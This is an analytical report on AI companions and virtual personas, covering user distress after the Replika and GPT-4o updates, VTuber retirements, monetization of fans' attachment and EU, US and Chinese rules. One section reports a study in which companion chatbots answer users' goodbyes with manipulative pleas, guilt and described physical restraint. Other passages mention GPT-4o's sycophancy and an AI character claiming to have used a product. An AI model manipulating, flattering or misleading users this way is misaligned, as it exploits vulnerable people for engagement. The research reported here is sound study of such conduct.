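A later version of De Freitas's research, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, compares the two episodes. According to Boles, it covers 54,861 posts from Reddit forums on Replika and ChatGPT, written in the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent for Replika and from 20 to 33 per cent for ChatGPT. Users in both forums wrote that their chatbot had gone or had become someone else. Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20 per cent in the Replika forum and 15 per cent in the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health.

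The rise for Replika is more than twice the 11 points the team found in its earlier analysis, so the measured effect depends heavily on which posts researchers collect and how they classify them. De Freitas told Boles that Reddit users probably react more extremely than the average person, though he expects the average person to react in the same direction.

OpenAI would have faced this problem even without marketing ChatGPT as a companion. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 of the most popular posts in a Reddit forum of more than 27,000 members who discuss their relationships with AI. Many of those relationships began by accident, while the person was using a chatbot for something else. When software grouped the posts by topic, coping with model updates and loss was one of six main clusters. An AI model then classified the posts in more detail,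 but a second model agreed with it only moderately, so the evidence that this topic exists is more reliable than the paper's percentages.

OpenAI also had reason to change GPT-4o's manner. In April 2025 it had withdrawn an update to the model within days because the update was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. GPT-5 was reportedly colder but also less sycophantic. A chatbot that praises every plan may be pleasant to talk to but give bad advice, and users who have grown fond of the praise are poorly placed to judge whether they would be better off without it. But the model's sycophancy does not explain why OpenAI had to make the change overnight, or why only paying customers could have the old model back.

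### Which changes go with the worst reactions

The Replika and GPT-4o cases are famous because users reacted so strongly, which makes them poor guides to retuning in general. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried to compare many cases by searching for news about 79 chatbot apps with at least a million downloads each, then searching separately for services that had closed. They found 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, ranging from the loss of a feature to a complete shutdown. Sixteen of the platforms were dedicated companions, including three mental health chatbots and a robot. The others were general assistants such as ChatGPT and Meta AI.

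The researchers measured six kinds of distress, including anxiety, loneliness and suicidal expression, in the language of Reddit posts and comments from forums devoted to each platform. They turned these measures into a daily series for each forum. A statistical model then used comparison forums that the event did not affect to estimate how the series would have continued without the disruption. The apparent effect is the difference between this estimate and the observed series. The model analysed all the events together, so the estimates for small forums with erratic data could use some information from similar cases.

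On average, anxiety, stress, suicidal expression and signs of active grief rose as soon as a disruption began. Do and colleagues had also rated each event on four risks:

- Relational discontinuity is the extent to which the change removes or restricts whatever users relied on to keep up the relationship.
- Population vulnerability concerns who the affected users are.
- A communication deficit means that the platform gave too little information about the change.
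- A transition-support deficit means that it gave users too little help in coping with the change, such as a way to export their data or keep the old version.

Relational discontinuity was the factor most consistently linked to worse reactions. Events that scored high on it were followed by larger immediate rises in suicidal expression, loneliness, stress, depression and grief. This finding fits the experiments on coldness, but comes from a different method and covers many more platforms. Poor transition support was also linked to worse reactions on several measures.

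Do and colleagues suggest that companies rate a planned change on the four risks before making it. Based on what an owner could have known on 2 February 2023, the Replika update would have scored badly on all four. It removed intimacy from characters that Luka offered as partners and spouses. De Freitas and colleagues describe the typical users as people with few offline friends, many of them going through a hard time. Luka gave no warning and offered no way to restore the earlier version for seven weeks.

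Do and colleagues counted an event only if there was a record of users objecting to it, except when a platform closed or users lost access to their companion. They did this to exclude trivial updates, but it also excludes substantial changes that users accepted or welcomed. The results therefore show which features go with worse reactions among changes that already caused trouble, but give little evidence of how often retuning causes trouble. When a change makes the news, upset users may also join the forums while contented ones stay silent, so part of the rise in distress could come from different people posting rather than from individuals feeling worse.

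None of this research measures what a change prevented. Character.AI, another companion service, came under legal and regulatory pressure after a 14-year-old user's suicide. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended chat by late November. Some young users found the loss of access highly distressing, but that does not show that the company was wrong. Any users the rule protected had no reason to post about it. Because forum posts reveal the harm from a safety measure within days but may never reveal its benefits, they are better evidence on how to make such a change than on whether to make it.

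### When someone else plays the character

VTuber agencies can retune a character more drastically than any software update by changing the performer. Two Japanese companies tried this in 2019.

Kizuna AI began posting videos in late 2016 and popularized the term "virtual YouTuber". In May 2019 the character's owner, Activ8, started releasing videos featuring several Kizuna AIs who looked the same but had different voices and temperaments. The company presented this as an experiment in letting one character exist as several people. Many viewers suspected that it was gradually replacing the original performer, whom it had never named, and fans in Japan and China protested as the new voices took up more of the videos. In 2020 a new management company confirmed that the original voice belonged to the actress Nozomi Kasuga and made her an adviser. It later gave the added versions their own names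 to separate them from the original.

The Game Club Project was a group of four characters, supposedly members of a high school gaming club, whose channel belonged to the company Unlimited. In April 2019 complaints about the performers' working conditions became public, and Unlimited apologised. It replaced all four performers in the following months but kept the characters' names, avatars and channel. Viewers responded to the new voices with many dislikes and cancelled subscriptions, and the group never recovered its earlier popularity.

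A theory of how people recognise an AI companion helps to explain why a new voice was so damaging. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (Ru, 2026) proposes that users judge whether a changed robot is still the same one by three kinds of information: how it looks, sounds and moves; what it is usually like; and what it has been to them personally. Some details count for much more than others, and which matter most may depend on the relationship. A voice can carry all three kinds at once, through its tone, its jokes and its references to shared events. When Unlimited changed the performers, fans lost nearly everything they knew the character by except the drawing.

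Ru developed the theory for robots that live with people for years and states that no existing experiment tests the whole of it. The two cases from 2019 do not settle whether it also applies to VTubers. Fans of the Game Club Project were upset about the new voices and about how the company had treated the people behind the old ones. Kizuna AI's fans also believed that a performer was losing her role. Nobody measured anger at the changes separately from anger about the performers' treatment. A companion app has no performer to feel sorry for, so the reaction to Replika is better evidence that a change of manner alone can upset people.

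Ru also suggests that people may accept a change more easily if they helped make it. Hatsune Miku seems to support this. She has sung in many styles and moods without raising doubts about who she is, presumably because users created those versions themselves and she had no official personality for them to contradict. Activ8's several Kizuna AIs were similar in principle, but the company imposed them on a character whose personality fans already knew.

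## What happens when a firm retires a persona?

When an owner retires a persona, fans lose a character they may have watched almost every day, although the performer is usually alive and may soon return as a different character. Most evidence on this loss concerns VTubers because so many have retired. By February 2024, the fan-written Virtual YouTuber Wiki listed 594 retired VTubers.

### Graduation, termination, hiatus and silence

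The word "graduation" entered Japanese show business in 1986, when Miharu Nakajima and Sonoko Kawai left the girl group Onyanko Club to pursue other careers. The word suited the group because most of its members were in high school, according to The Magic Rain's *Why Are VTuber Graduations Such A Big Deal?* Other idol groups adopted it as a euphemism for leaving, and it spread to VTubers because agencies first promoted many of them as virtual idols.

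In *Can't believe I'm crying over an anime girl*, Lee, Wang and Lu (2025) sorted VTuber retirements into four types, starting from the wiki's categories.

- In a graduation, the performer and the agency part amicably, at least officially.
- In a termination, the agency ends the contract with immediate effect, and the VTuber usually gets no chance to say goodbye.
- Sometimes a performer dies, and family or friends tell the fans.
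- An inactive VTuber stops posting without explanation. The performer may have died in these cases too, without viewers ever finding out.

The typology has no category for a hiatus, an open-ended pause that may or may not become a retirement, which leaves fans unsure whether to wait. The best-known example is Kizuna AI, whose owner held a concert to mark the start of an indefinite hiatus. Lee and colleagues cite a study that compared comments about this hiatus on the Chinese video site Bilibili with comments about the deaths of human celebrities. Kizuna AI's fans wrote "good night" and "come back", while the celebrities' fans wrote "death" and "forever".

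An agency can hold a "graduation" for a performer who is leaving over a dispute, so the name for a retirement is a poor guide to the reason for it. Some fans take "graduation" as a polite term for dismissal.

### Kiryu Coco and Uruha Rushia

To choose cases for closer study, one of the researchers searched Reddit for discussion of every retired VTuber on the wiki's list. Two stood out, and both had belonged to hololive.

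The character Kiryu Coco was a dragon who had come to Japan as a language student. Coco streamed in Japanese and English and reviewed memes that fans posted on hololive's Reddit forum. In June 2021, hololive announced Coco's "graduation", or retirement, about three weeks ahead. Around half a million people watched the farewell stream simultaneously on 1 July, which included conversations with colleagues and a virtual concert. The old videos stayed on YouTube.

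Uruha Rushia was a jealous, possessive necromancer character who streamed only in Japanese. On 24 February 2022 hololive terminated the performer's contract with immediate effect, saying that she had breached it. Rushia had no farewell stream, and about a month later all the channel's videos disappeared from public view. Rushia and Coco each had about 1.4 million YouTube subscribers, and viewers had spent roughly $3 million on paid messages to each of them.

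In May 2024 Lee and colleagues collected 2,043 posts and 28,175 comments from the Reddit forums for hololive, for VTubers in general and for each of the two characters. They kept only English posts and comments written after the announcement and mainly about the retired VTuber. This left 1,293 posts and 12,362 comments (13,655 items), covering nearly three years.

Two researchers labelled every item by hand, after practising on samples until they agreed closely. They took labels for six emotions and three ways of coping from earlier research on grief for celebrities and fictional characters, and added others as they read, including respect, loyalty, regret and concern for the performer. A post could have several labels. For each emotion, the team then used a regression model to estimate how the odds of it appearing in a post changed with each day after the announcement and differed between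 the two VTubers.

### What the fans felt

The middle column of the table compares the odds of finding each emotion in a post about Coco with the odds for Rushia. A figure of 1 would mean no difference, and 0.09 means the odds were about a tenth as high for Coco.

| Emotion | Coco relative to Rushia | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for the performer | 0.06 | Fell |
| Disapproval | 0.09 | Fell |
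| Confusion | 0.36 | Fell |
| Shock | 0.58 | Fell |
| Sadness | 1.36 | Fell |
| Loyalty | 2.13 | Rose |
| Love | 3.16 | Rose for three weeks, then fell |
| Respect | 9.01 | Steady overall, rose for Coco |
| Longing | No clear difference | No clear change |
| Regret | Not given | Rose for Rushia, fell for Coco |

Rushia's termination provoked far more worry and anger than Coco's graduation. Fans directed most of their anger at hololive, partly for denying Rushia a last stream, though some blamed the performer for breaking the contract. Coco's fans wrote that the three weeks' notice and the farewell stream had eased the pain.

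The result for sadness is unclear. Lee and colleagues write that fans were less sad about Coco, but the coefficient they print indicates that sadness was more common in posts about Coco, so one of the two must be wrong.

Fans got over some feelings much faster than others. The odds of finding concern for the performer halved roughly every ten days, partly because fans learned that she was doing well under a new persona. The odds of finding sadness fell by only about 0.3 per cent a day, or around two-thirds over a year, although they fell faster for Coco. The odds of finding loyalty to Rushia doubled in a year. Regret, usually over not having watched or supported the VTuber more, also grew among Rushia's fans.

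The people writing the posts changed over the period these trends cover. Someone who still posts in a forum about a VTuber two years after the retirement is probably among the most devoted fans, while people who recovered quickly or found the forum too painful have stopped posting. Loyalty in the posts could therefore rise from month to month even if no individual fan became more loyal.

Some fans described headaches, trembling and sleeplessness, and a few posts hinted at self-harm. Others compared the retirement to losing a friend or relative, while saying they knew the performer was alive and were surprised by their own reaction. Casual viewers were upset too, which Lee and colleagues attributed to a feeling that every hololive VTuber belonged to one family. Experience of earlier retirements did not seem to help much, and one fan wrote that an eighth graduation felt the same as the others.

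Two cases aren't enough to establish why fans reacted so much worse to the termination. Rushia's fans got no notice or farewell, soon lost her videos, and had to deal with an accusation against the performer, any of which could have caused the anger. Coco's meme reviews had helped build hololive's Reddit forum, so she had unusually close ties with the people in the sample, which may explain much of the respect. Reddit's users are also younger and more often male and American than the general population, so Japanese fans may have reacted differently.

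### How the fans coped

Lee and colleagues found the three ways of coping they expected from research on dead celebrities. Fans made tributes, shared memories of how they had discovered the VTuber, and reminded one another of the VTuber's achievements. Hundreds sang together on one recording, and others bought public advertising space to display fan art. Before leaving, Coco had mentioned a possible return after 500 years, and years later fans were still counting down.

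Some fans also coped by buying merchandise, imagining Coco coming back as a manager, or asking for recommendations of similar VTubers. Some stopped watching VTubers for a while. A few of Rushia's fans counted down the last 24 hours before the videos were removed, and stayed on the channel's page to watch them disappear.

Other fans of Rushia divided up the videos and saved copies before the deadline. The copies infringed copyright, and VTuber agencies regularly have such archives taken down, which left some fans feeling alienated from the company. An agency may have good reasons to withdraw a video, such as content that breached the performer's contract. But fans use the videos to remember the character, and many asked about them as soon as they heard of the retirement. Leaving them online costs an owner much less than keeping the character active.

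### Fans who police other people's grief

Grief policing means telling other people how they ought to mourn. Earlier research found that it was everywhere in Facebook comments about dead celebrities because strangers had different ideas of what was proper. In the VTuber forums, grief policing was less common and mostly friendly. Fans asked one another to be understanding, not to blame anyone without evidence, and to keep the subject out of other hololive VTubers' live chats unless those VTubers raised it.

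Much of the friction came from outsiders, who arrived when the most popular posts appeared on a page for all Reddit users. Some called the grief creepy and asked why a forum sounded like a funeral when nobody had died. Regulars patiently explained what a graduation was. Moderators temporarily stopped all new posts on the hololive forum after both announcements. Most fans accepted this as a way to prevent spam, although some thought it lasted too long.

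Lee and colleagues' study probably misses a good deal of policing among fans because it collected comments on posts but not the replies, where one fan would usually tell another off. It also excluded deleted posts. People were less polite in the live chats that Wei studied, where 6.5 per cent of a sample of harassing messages to returning performers mainly attacked the viewers, for example as fools who were making the performer rich.

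### Do fans move on to other streamers?

*The Circulate and Recapture Dynamic of Fan Mobility in Agency-Affiliated VTuber Networks* (Murakami and Yoshida, 2025) measures how often viewers change favourites in ordinary times. It uses the live chats of 458 VTubers who started in 2022 or 2023, 341 of them with agencies and 117 independent. The data run to February 2025 and contain 190 million messages from about two million people. The study defines a viewer's favourite in a given month as the channel where that person posted the most messages.

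Fans of agency VTubers changed favourites more often than fans of independent VTubers but kept watching for longer. On average, 60 per cent of agency fans still active the next month had a new favourite, compared with 49 per cent of independent VTubers' fans. Half of the agency fans posted in each of the next three months, compared with 39 per cent of the others. Murakami and Yoshida suggest that joint streams and shared events help viewers move from one agency VTuber to another, and sometimes back again.

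Many fans of an agency VTuber therefore already know another streamer they like, which should make a retirement easier to bear. But moving between two active channels is very different from losing one. The measure also overstates how changeable viewers are. Someone who posts 20 messages to one VTuber and 19 to another in May, then the reverse in June, counts as having changed favourites even though they are still interested in both.

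The sample leaves out channels that had closed or gone private by the end of the collection, which probably excludes some of the most abrupt retirements. It also leaves out VTubers who started before 2022, including Coco and Rushia, so a viewer who moved to one of them would appear to have stopped watching. Because Murakami and Yoshida put all agencies in one group, a fan who left hololive for its rival Nijisanji would count as having stayed.

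Wei's data, which track fans after actual retirements, are less encouraging. Most of the paying fans who did not follow the performer took up no new VTuber. Most fans may find another streamer in an ordinary month, but the evidence does not show that most paying fans do so after a retirement.

Neither study measured grief. A fan who is active in a new chat may still miss the old character, and one who disappears may have found another hobby. The Reddit posts suggest that the sharpest distress usually fades, though sadness takes months to fade. Nobody has tracked the wellbeing of the same fans for years after a retirement, so the number who suffer lasting harm is unknown.

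### Gawr Gura's graduation

Gawr Gura, a shark character, started in 2020 in hololive's first English-language group and became the most-subscribed VTuber on YouTube, with more than 4.5 million subscribers. In April 2025 Gura told fans that she would graduate on 1 May, mainly because of "disagreements with management and company direction", according to Tubefilter's *After Gawr Gura’s split with Hololive, what’s next* (2025). Essential Japan's *Gawr Gura to leave Hololive due to “differences with management”* reported that COVER, which owns hololive and keeps the character, said it had respected her wishes and accepted her request. Both accounts may be true, but fans learned about the disagreement only because the performer mentioned it.

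COVER gave fans some time to adjust. It accepted letters to Gura until the last day and kept the videos for paying channel members available until 1 August, according to The Magic Rain's *Hololive English VTuber Gawr Gura To Graduate This May 1st*. COVER also acknowledged that the news might be difficult for many, in a statement reproduced in Anime Corner's *Gawr Gura Announces Graduation*. Gura's departure came at a bad time for English-speaking fans. Nanashi Mumei, also from hololive, had graduated three days earlier, and Nijisanji's Fulgur Ovid was due to graduate four days after Gura.

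According to The Magic Rain's essay, fans of a retired VTuber lose the streams, a daily routine and the VTuber's on-screen friendships with colleagues, which many had followed as closely as the VTuber. Fan communities also often break up once their members no longer have a character in common. Because performers keep quiet about a former persona, old fans cannot easily reminisce with them.

Gura's effect on COVER's income is hard to isolate. Revenue was about 9.6 billion yen in April to June 2025, the quarter in which she left, up 50.1 per cent from a year earlier, according to Logmi Finance's *FY2026/3 Q1*. Streaming revenue fell slightly from the previous quarter. COVER attributed this partly to a shortage of events and partly to retirements in the previous financial year, which had ended a month before Gura left, and said its audience was still growing, helped by new performers. Logmi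 Finance reported that, for the full year, the company blamed weaker streaming and online shop sales on changes in its line-up, the "community environment" and American tariffs, but did not say how much each contributed.

COVER still grew in the year it lost its biggest star, because concerts, trading cards and licensing brought in more money. An agency with dozens of characters can absorb a retirement even when it is a serious loss to that character's fans.

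### BABYQUEEN's invented pregnancy

BABYQUEEN was a virtual K-pop-style girl group owned by a student in China, who worked with a few friends who also liked the music. Between 7 and 10 September 2026, the group's social media account introduced five members with school photographs, selfies and names in three languages. The posts did not label the pictures as AI-generated, according to 虎嗅网. The account advertised a song with the same title as one by the real group IVE, then stopped posting for about a month.

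On 12 October the account announced that a member, Mity, was suspending all activities. The next day it published a letter in Mity's name saying that she was pregnant and would leave the group temporarily to rest. About an hour later the group announced a comeback. It returned on 14 October with four members and a cover of a hit by another real group, aespa, using the original music video.

By the time the cover came out, the student had already admitted that the story was fiction. She wrote that she could not run so many characters alone and had picked an unsuitable way to remove one. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk reported that she told fans she had earned no money from the group. The pregnancy made BABYQUEEN famous, but there is little sign that anybody mourned Mity, and readers joked that the owner had forgotten to renew a subscription. The group was a month old and little known, and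 according to 虎嗅网 the same handful of accounts wrote most of the replies to its posts.

Critics objected mainly to the use of pregnancy as the reason. A writer for 凤凰网 argued that pregnancy brings real women physical risk, interrupted careers and years of care, and that the group had reduced all this to a plot device. The writer also cited Lil Miquela, an American virtual influencer who announced a leukaemia diagnosis in May 2025. The announcement was part of a campaign for a bone marrow donor charity, which labelled the partnership and based the script on real patients' experiences. Many people still found it disrespectful for a character who could never be ill to describe having cancer in the first person.

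After the mistake, people insulted the bodies of the student and her friends and harassed their families. IBTimes UK's *Creators of AI K-Pop Group BABYQUEEN Admit Faking Member's Pregnancy* (2026) points out that the creators could have retired the character instead. A company would have had a public relations department to respond to the anger.

Gura could tell fans why she was leaving, even though her account differed from COVER's. Mity had no performer who could contradict the letter, so the truth came out only when the owner confessed. The letter also said the absence was temporary, although the owner had already decided to drop the character. A company that did this with a popular AI performer could keep fans waiting, and perhaps paying, for a return it had never planned.

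### When the performer survives

Evidence from companion apps and VTuber fandom has to be combined with care, because a VTuber's performer usually remains after the persona is retired, while a chatbot has no performer. Some of what fans wrote about Rushia expressed fear for the performer's mental health or anger at how her employer had treated her. But VTuber fans can also take comfort in knowing that the performer is well, and can often follow her to a new channel, which users of a discontinued chatbot cannot do.

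Even so, finding the performer again does not always restore what fans have lost. Lee and colleagues found that some fans tracked down the new persona but gradually stopped watching because it was "not the same". The performer's personality was the same, but the look, the kinds of streams and the colleagues had changed. When the manner of Replika's companions changed in 2023, many users also felt that their companion had gone, even though its name and face remained. Both groups seem to have been attached to a whole character, so keeping one part of it was not enough.

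Both bodies of evidence also suggest that how an owner handles the change matters. Coco's fans, who had notice and a farewell, reacted with less anger and alarm than Rushia's. Do and colleagues linked poor support during a disruption to worse distress among chatbot users, and in De Freitas's experiments the chance to return to an old version reduced mourning. Each finding is weak alone, but they come from different methods and groups of people, so it is reasonable to expect warning and support to help fans of an AI performer too.

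The size of the harm does not carry over from Replika users to celebrity fans in the same way. De Freitas's participants reacted to an imaginary update, whereas Lee and colleagues counted emotions in public posts about real events. Replika attracted many people with few friends offline, who talked to it in private, while hololive's fans mourned in forums with thousands of others who understood. The share of Replika users who mentioned mental health problems therefore poorly predicts how many fans of a celebrity would be in trouble.

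An AI celebrity such as Yuri would fall between the two groups. Its fans share one public character, as VTuber fans do, but no performer could take its jokes and manner to a new channel. No one has studied the retirement of an AI performer with a large, long-standing audience. COVER cannot bring Gura back without the woman who played her, but a studio that keeps an AI celebrity's model, instructions and stored memory could restart the character years later. Fans who know this may find it hard to accept any farewell as final, and have reason to keep campaigning, as GPT-4o's users did.

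## How do firms make money from fans' attachment, and when is that unfair?

Fans who hope a character will return may keep paying for its membership or buying its merchandise. Owners earn money from fans' attachment in six main ways, which differ in who pays and how much the income depends on one persona.

| Source of income | Who pays | Dependence on one persona |
|---|---|---|
| Channel memberships | Fans, monthly | High, because the fee goes to one character's channel |
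| Paid messages in live chat | Fans, during a stream | High, because the fan is paying for that character's attention |
| Merchandise | Fans, per item | High for the fan, lower for an agency with many characters |
| Concerts | Fans, per ticket | High for a solo show, lower for a group show |
| Brand deals | Advertisers | Low, because the brand can hire another character |
| Premium companion features | Users, monthly or once | Very high, because each user has their own character |

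Income from memberships and paid messages depends on the whole character, and most paying fans do not follow a performer to a new persona. The big agencies rely more on merchandise. An agency can make up for one character's lost sales with other income, as COVER did in the year it lost Gawr Gura, even if the fans who bought that character's merchandise see no substitute.

Realistic AI performers depend mostly on advertisers for income. The cheapest advertisement with one of them, Fang Taozi, had a list price of 168,000 yuan, according to 虎嗅网. AI talent shows, in which generated characters compete like trainees on a pop-idol programme, also sell product placements. One show, with contestants based on the signs of the zodiac, had 300 million plays in under three months and signed three commercial partners. A bread company paid for an episode in which the AI trainees toured its factory. Such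 characters are cheap to run because seven or eight people can produce daily posts for more than ten accounts. By contrast, a livestream by Luo Tianyi, a Chinese singing-software character launched in 2012, needs about 30 people and costs around a million yuan.

虎嗅网 argues that brands are buying the novelty of an AI idol, not a particular character. Fans supply the audience, but brands are the owner's customers, so the owner loses little by dropping a character that people like but advertisers don't.

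### When does it become unfair?

Firms can make money from fans' attachment fairly, since a fan who pays for a VTuber's attention and gets it has received what they paid for. The trade can become unfair if the firm deceives fans about something that matters to them, pressures them when they are upset or trying to leave, or sells them something it can take back at any time.

Firms can deceive fans about how their money is used, as VShojo did when it spent money that fans had given for charity. They can also deceive fans about the character. BABYQUEEN's owner invented a pregnancy for an obscure AI singer. A firm that did the same for a popular AI singer and then sold get-well merchandise would be deceiving fans about the story to take their money.

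A character's retirement is an obvious time for a company to pressure fans, because grieving fans are often ready to spend. Selling keepsakes to fans who want them is reasonable, but it would be unfair to invent a shortage or to stage a final farewell for a character the company already planned to bring back.

Fans can keep a plush toy after a character is withdrawn, but they can lose a membership, a chatbot companion or an archive of members' videos, because these exist only on systems that someone else controls. Selling temporary access is often harmless, since concerts also end and monthly subscribers know they have bought only a month. It is more objectionable when the seller implies that the purchase will last. Luka, for example, sold lifetime Replika subscriptions and then removed a feature that many subscribers had paid for. An owner could also profit from withdrawing a character by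 charging for its return. OpenAI came close to this when it restored GPT-4o only for paying customers, although there is no sign that it withdrew the model for that purpose.

### Companions that plead when users say goodbye

The best evidence on pressure comes from companion apps, which earn money from subscriptions, extras and advertising and so gain when users stay longer. A user who types "goodbye" tells the app they are about to leave, and *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how the apps respond. De Freitas also led the research on Replika's 2023 update.

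The team first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three datasets, between 11.5 and 23.2 per cent of conversations contained a farewell phrase, and the share exceeded half among some of the most engaged users.

They then audited six apps, with the AI model GPT-4o playing the user. In 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four messages with a character, said it was leaving and recorded the reply. Two researchers read all 1,200 replies and almost always agreed on which were manipulative.

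| App | Farewells that met a manipulative reply |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's main figure, 37.4 per cent, is the average for the first five apps and excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, which the team studied as a contrast. With Flourish, the average is 31 per cent. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested the user was leaving too soon. Others claimed the character would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. A few ignored the goodbye.

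Software typed what the abstract calls "real farewells", so the audit measures how the apps reply, not how often real users get such replies. It also does not show that the companies planned these replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the team picked popular characters at random, and users create many of the characters on such services. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from the companies' instructions, from training that rewards long conversations, or from a side effect of training. Companion apps can work without this behaviour, though, as Flourish does.

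To test whether the tactics work, the team recruited American adults for a 15-minute chat with "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-4. Participants then had to send a goodbye, and Jessie gave one of six replies chosen at random. They could leave at once or continue for up to ten more minutes. The analysis covered 1,161 people, roughly 200 for each reply. In a later experiment, another 1,137 people read a similar exchange on an imaginary app and rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines both experiments.

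| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Grabs the user's arm and says no | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |

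De Freitas and colleagues report a "fourteenfold" increase only for the number of messages sent, and only for the last reply in the table. People who received that reply sent 3.60 further messages on average, compared with 0.23 after a neutral goodbye. They also wrote six times as many words and stayed five times as long. These multiples are large partly because people who got a neutral goodbye did almost nothing afterwards. The most effective tactic kept people for about 80 extra seconds.

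Participants stayed because the promise of one more thing made them curious, or because the needier and more forceful replies made them angry enough to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves. Among 250 people who wrote at least one more message after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters said again that they were leaving, and 43 per cent answered politely, as if Jessie might be hurt. In a further experiment on 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it can work without a long relationship.

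The results on quitting matter for regulation because they suggest that competition between apps is unlikely to remove the most effective reply. People disliked the clinging and coercive replies and said they would leave the app, so a company has a commercial reason to avoid them. Participants rated the most effective reply as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but were no more inclined to quit the imaginary company's app, complain or sue. The case for calling it manipulation is that the character had no particular thing to say, and the line existed only to delay the user's exit. One might object that friends also remember one more thing at the door, and that 80 seconds is a short delay.

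The participants were paid and talked only once, to a character they didn't know. Nobody has measured how the same replies, repeated nightly, affect teenagers or lonely people who love the character. The results also don't carry over directly to celebrities, because a character that addresses everyone at once cannot time a plea to the moment one fan says goodbye. They would apply if an owner added private chats with the celebrity.

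### Can a character endorse a product it cannot use?

In August 2026, the company withdrew a contact-lens advertisement in which Fang Taozi said in the first person that the coloured lenses were comfortable after a day's wear. A synthetic character has no eyes, so it could not have known how they felt. The Phoenix news site later reported a fine of 68,000 yuan (about $9,500).

A viewer could know that Fang Taozi is artificial and still assume that somebody on the team had tried the lenses, which weakens the best defence of the clip, that its AI label left nobody fooled. The clip had the form of a personal review and appeared among others showing the character's supposed daily life. Cartoon mascots have praised breakfast cereal for decades without scandal, but their enthusiasm gives a buyer no information, whereas a report that a lens stayed comfortable all day is what a buyer wants to know.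 The picture was also poor evidence, because a lens on a generated eye does not show how the real product looks on anyone.

A character can honestly state a product's price or list its colours if the company behind the character takes responsibility for the facts. It can also lend its style to a brand, as Yuri has done for The North Face and the carmaker Voyah. It cannot honestly report an experience unless a person had it. A VTuber's performer can truthfully call a game fun after playing it, but not say that the avatar's lipstick lasted until evening.

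### What advertisers must disclose now

New York has the rule that fits most closely. Since June 2026, it has required anyone who makes an advertisement and knows it contains a synthetic performer to disclose this conspicuously. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law covers AI-generated figures that pass for human performers but do not resemble any identifiable one. Fang Taozi fits that description, but an anime-style VTuber probably does not.

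Since October 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission has banned testimonials that misrepresent whether the person giving them exists or has used the product. Labeling a testimonial "AI-generated" may keep it from misleading people about whether the speaker exists, but not about whether the speaker has used the product.

China has required visible labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. Its advertising law also forbids endorsers to recommend products they have not used, but defines an endorser as a person or organisation. 虎嗅网 concluded in September that the rules could not apply to an AI character and that it was hard to say who was responsible. The fine suggests that the gap in the rules was smaller than 虎嗅网 thought. But it doesn't settle the argument about eyes, because Chinese law treats coloured contact lenses as medical devices, which no endorser may advertise.

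The EU's AI Act requires disclosure of deepfakes but defines them by their resemblance to existing people, objects, places or events, so it probably doesn't cover an invented person in an invented place.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The European Commission's *Making your online experience fairer* (2026) announced a proposal on 11 November for a Digital Fairness Act. The act is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments may still change any of it. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 countries. According to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would bind any trader that targets consumers in the EU, wherever the trader is based. An agency in Tokyo with a shop for European fans would therefore have to comply.

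**Manipulative design.** Article 10 would forbid traders to run online interfaces "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". An existing EU ban with similar wording covers only online platforms, while this one would cover every trader with an online interface (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). An annex lists ten practices that would always be illegal. *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (财联社, 2026), a Chinese news agency's summary of press reports on a leaked draft, says they include making cancellation harder than signing up, presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, repeatedly asking users to reverse a decision, and faking notifications that somebody has contacted them.

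The ban on repeated requests might cover a companion that begs a user three times to stay. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal also makes clear that continuing to use a service counts as a commercial decision. This matters for the farewell tactics because they win extra time, not an immediate purchase. A single "one more thing" is not obviously on the list, so a regulator would have to use the general ban and prove that the reply was likely to manipulate.

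The proposal touches on companions in Article 17, which concerns features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, rewards for daily streaks and certain interactions with AI. According to 财联社, the leaked draft covered AI systems that simulate a personal relationship to keep people interacting. Adults would have a right to switch such features off. It is easy to see how this would work for autoplay but not for a companion, because the simulated relationship is the product. A switch would be useful if it stopped the companion's pleading but kept its affection. If it turned the companion into a plain assistant, users would have to choose between the whole character and none of it.

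The rules for children would be stricter. In September the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would require AI companions open to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). The same duty would apply to general chatbots. Roeingh asks how a company could test for a harm that may take months to appear. China already bans human-like AI services from inducing dependence, so regulators there face the same difficulty.

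Article 11 would require influencers to mark each paid post with the word "advertisement" or the phrase "commercial collaboration", and would require brands to make sure they do. The definition covers traders who use "their popularity among their audience" to promote products for payment. A synthetic celebrity is not a trader, but its owner is, and courts would presumably treat the character's popularity as the owner's. Article 11 concerns payment, so it would not require the owner to disclose that the influencer is artificial. If the character falsely claimed to have worn a contact lens, the ordinary rules on misleading advertising would apply.

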